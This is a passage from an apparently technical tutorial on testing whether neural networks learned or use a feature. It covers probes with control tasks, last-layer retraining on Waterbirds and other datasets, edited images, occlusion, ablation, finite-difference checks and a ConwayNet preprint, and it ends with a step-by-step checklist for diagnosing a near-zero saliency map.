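| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so it used its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

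Control tasks assume that a network's activations cannot encode random tags, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its own probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed the other way. The paper objects that activations that preserve the identity of each word contain everything the control task needs. The objection seems right, and it means that low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's success comes from the probe rather than the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says only that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell which is responsible.

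A good control targets the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning lead to a successful patch. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the cross-bar, the shortcut would probably be the amount of ink, so one could shuffle the labels among digits with equal ink.

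A linear probe can also fail to detect a feature that the network encodes. Suppose two neurons are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the feature is present exactly when the neurons differ. No linear probe on these two neurons can exceed 75 per cent accuracy, although their activations completely determine whether the feature is present.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a linear classifier on the features below it, so fitting a new last layer is a form of probing. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to test whether networks that rely on backgrounds have also learned the objects.

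Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. A network can therefore have high average accuracy while failing on the mismatched images, so they report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They froze every layer of the trained network except the last, then fitted a new last layer on a small set of held-out images in which all four combinations were equally common. They did the same for three other datasets.

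| Dataset | Label | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | blond or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | toxic or not | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

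For the two image datasets, the gain is large enough that the frozen layers must have encoded the bird and the hair colour. It's less clear when they learned these features, because the image networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has many birds. With a new last layer, a network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7 per cent, while one that had trained only on Waterbirds went from 6.9 to 53.9 per cent. Most of the bird features therefore came from ImageNet. On CelebA, a network trained from random weights went from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent, so it had learned hair colour from the task.

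A further experiment controlled for features that transfer from one task to another. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, which determined the label. When the top half also predicted the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0 per cent on test images whose halves disagreed. With a 7 or 9 as the lower picture, fitting a new last layer raised this to 99 per cent. But a control network trained only on the top halves reached 92 per cent after the same procedure, because features that separate 0 from 1 also work fairly well for 7 and 9. Only the 7-point difference is evidence that the first network had learned something about the lower digit. When the lower picture was a piece of clothing or a vehicle, the network did about as well as its control, so there was no evidence that it had learned the lower picture. When the top half predicted the label 99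 or 95 per cent of the time in training, the network did better than its control with all three kinds of lower picture.

Premise 4 fails for the 7-and-9 network. If its saliency map were dark on the lower half, it would be fair to conclude that the network's decisions hardly depended on that half, but wrong to conclude that the network had learned nothing about it.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. A retrained layer's accuracy is therefore evidence about the intended feature only when measured on test data where the misleading feature doesn't help.

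### Held-out data and edited images

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a feature, which a probe cannot show, is to run the network on new data in which only that feature determines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by placing the birds on a plain grey background and testing networks whose last layer they had not retrained.

| Background matched the bird in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, bird on grey |
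| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds classified about 94 per cent of birds correctly on a grey background. It used the bird, but failed on normal images because it gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If a water bird adds 2 to the score for "water bird" and a land background adds −3, the network misclassifies the full image even though it classifies the bird correctly on grey.

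Even a plain background may resemble one class more than another. Blanking the top half of a stacked image leaves that half black, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that an empty area may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network could therefore still be basing its answer on the empty half.

Counterfactual edits keep the image more natural by changing only one feature. In an image of a 4, for example, one could erase the cross-bar or draw a line that closes the top, then record the change in the logit for 4 minus the logit for 9. Another such edit is to swap the background. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer for nine broad classes to an ImageNet network and got about 92 per cent accuracy for objects on black backgrounds and 86 per cent for objects on random backgrounds. The network therefore relied mainly on the object, but a conflicting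 background could still cause errors.

Edits rarely change only one thing. Erasing the bar also removes ink, and pasting in an object leaves an outline that the network may respond to. A control edit that removes the same amount of ink elsewhere helps separate the effect of losing the bar from the effect of losing ink.

### Noise, occlusion and ablation

Covering a group of pixels, or replacing them with noise, needs no drawing skill and can be done to thousands of images at once. The group should cover the whole feature, since a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier much, and the control should cover the same number of pixels elsewhere. Accuracy may still fall only because the altered images are unlike the training data, which is the problem remove-and-retrain was designed to avoid. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making a learned feature seem unused. For example, covering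 one of two visible wheels can leave the prediction unchanged even if the network relies on wheels. Likely substitutes should therefore be covered together as well as separately.

Ablation makes the change inside the network, which avoids unnatural pixels. Suppose a probe has found a direction u in the activations, scaled to length 1, that tracks the feature. Let m be the average of uᵀh over many images. Replacing h with

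h′ = h − (uᵀh − m)u

sets every image to the average value along u and leaves all other directions unchanged. Running the rest of the network on h′ shows how much the output depended on that direction. Random directions can serve as controls.

The result of this test depends on the replacement value. In the toy digit network, h₁ is already 0 for a closed top, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, which repeats the gradient's error. If half of the digits have h₁ = 0 and half have h₁ = 1, the average is 0.5, and replacing h₁ with that average lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.8. Replacing h₂ with any value leaves the score unchanged, as it should for an unused feature.

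Ablation has weaknesses similar to covering pixels. It may produce activations that no real image produces, and later layers may recover the feature from other directions. The probe's direction may also carry a second feature, or include neurons that only help cancel noise, like suppressor variables in linear models, so a large effect could come from something other than the intended feature.

### Finite differences

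For local sensitivity, the gradient is already the right quantity, provided the software computed it correctly. A finite difference checks this with two forward passes. For a direction v and a small step ε,

[S(x + εv) − S(x − εv)] / 2ε

should be close to Σ vᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Setting v to 1 on the pixels of a cross-bar and 0 elsewhere tests the whole bar at once.

The step must be neither too large nor too small. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 20 are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If the score is about 20 and the step ε is 10⁻⁵, rounding the score can shift the estimate by about 0.1. A step of 0.01 reduces this error to about 0.0001, but the score's slope may change over the larger step. Using 64-bit arithmetic allows a small step without much rounding error.

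Larger steps are still useful as a separate test because they can reveal saturation. When x₁ = 2 in the toy digit network, lowering x₁ by 0.01 or by 1 leaves the score at 1.3. Lowering it by 1.5 reduces the score to 0.8, and lowering it by 2 reduces the score to 0.3.

### ConwayNet

Cohen and Gilmore applied several of these tests to the same networks. Their ConwayNet paper, from November 2026, is an unreviewed preprint, and Cohen has a patent application pending on the method, so the results need independent confirmation. The method adds a rule based on the Game of Life cellular automaton to a network's layers. The rule, which training cannot change, adjusts each unit's output according to the activity around the corresponding position in the layer's input.

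A gradient can therefore travel back through a layer by two routes, through the learned weights or through the fixed rule. In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers and 96.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the full input gradient was about 4 × 10⁻² per pixel. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the route through the rule, the gradient fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, the level of rounding error. The rule multiplies the gradient on the learned route by a factor close to zero for about 80 per cent of the units, and these factors compound over the layers.

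A map of the learned route alone would therefore be black for a network that recognises digits well. This counterexample is somewhat indirect, because blocking a route in the backward pass no longer gives the derivative of the network's output, and the full map is not faint. Still, the result shows that a network can learn successfully even when the gradient through its learned weights is tiny.

Cohen and Gilmore also compared the full maps with a noising test. They replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random values and measured accuracy. The table gives the map's brightness per pixel on the digit relative to the background, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means equal and +1 means ten times as bright.

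| Network | Map after training | Map before training | Normal accuracy | Digit noised | Background noised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, with the rule | +1.13 | +0.89 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, plain | +0.47 | +1.09 | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Ten-layer, with the rule | +0.71 | +0.36 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Ten-layer, plain | +0.30 | 0.00 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |

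The map and the noising test agree for the convolutional network with the rule, where noise on the digit lowered accuracy far more than noise on the background. They disagree for the ten-layer network with the rule. Its map was about five times as bright on the digit, yet noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the digit (16.7 points against 11.2). Cohen and Gilmore conclude that this map reflects the sensitivity built into the rule rather than what the network relies on.

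However, the plain convolutional network shows the same disagreement without any rule. Its map was three times as bright on the digit as on the background, but noise on the background lowered its accuracy by 32.0 points and noise on the digit by 24.6. This may be because MNIST backgrounds are almost uniformly black, so random specks there are unlike anything in the training data, and some may resemble strokes. The noising test may therefore measure how fragile the network is to strange backgrounds more than how much it relies on normal ones. Adding a single short stroke to the background would be a milder test.

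The plain convolutional network's map also became less concentrated on the digit during training. Per pixel, the digit was about 12 times as bright as the background before training and 3 times as bright afterwards, when the network was 99.0 per cent accurate. These ratios do not show whether the map as a whole became fainter, but they do show that a feature can lose brightness relative to its surroundings while the network learns to classify by it.

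Finite differences showed a separate problem with the maps of the convolutional network with the rule. These maps come from a surrogate gradient that holds the first layer's image statistics fixed. When Cohen and Gilmore changed an image's contrast, this gradient's error was 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value, while a gradient that included the statistics matched the finite difference almost exactly. Neither gradient matched well in random directions, because many background positions tie for the median that the layer uses, which puts a kink in the function. The error affected the map's size more than its pattern. On MNIST, the two gradients typically differed by 75 per cent of the map's norm, but their rank correlation was 0.97.

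### Steps to take with a near-zero map

Suppose the saliency map of a handwritten 4 is almost black on the cross-bar. The following tests of whether the network learned the cross-bar run roughly from least to most laborious, and it makes sense to stop once one of them answers the question.

1. Print the raw gradients and recompute them in 64-bit arithmetic. If the raw values are sizeable, the bar was dark because of the colour scale. If exact zeros become small nonzero values, they came from rounding.
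2. Differentiate the logit for 4 minus the logit for 9, and note the input units. If a map that was faint all over now has values of ordinary size, the earlier one was faint because of softmax confidence or a shift in the logits.
3. Compare the gradient with a finite difference over the whole bar. A mismatch suggests a modified backward pass, a kink or a badly chosen step. If both are near zero, the output really is insensitive to small changes in the bar of this image, though larger changes may still matter.
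4. Erase the bar in stages, and make control edits of the same size elsewhere. If only erasing the bar changes the logit difference substantially, the network uses the bar here and the gradient missed it. If nothing changes, erase the bar together with any feature that could replace it, because one edit at a time cannot rule out redundancy.
5. Collect or draw new 4s and 9s that differ only in the bar. High accuracy establishes that the network uses the bar in general. Accuracy near 50 per cent, if the images look realistic and step 4 also found no effect, is good evidence that it does not.
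6. If the network seems not to use the bar, fit linear probes for it at several layers, and fit the same probes to untrained networks and to shuffled labels. Accuracy clearly above both baselines establishes that training led the network to encode the bar, so "not learned" would be wrong in that sense. If small nonlinear probes also do no better than the baselines, that is strong evidence that the network did not learn the bar, though a different probe could still find it.
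7. If a probe succeeds, replace its direction with the average value and run the rest of the network. If the logit difference changes much more than it does for random directions, the network probably uses the feature after all, and the edits in step 4 may have left a substitute in place. If it doesn't change, the network most likely encodes the bar without using it, and retraining the last layer on data where the bar matters may be enough to make it do so.
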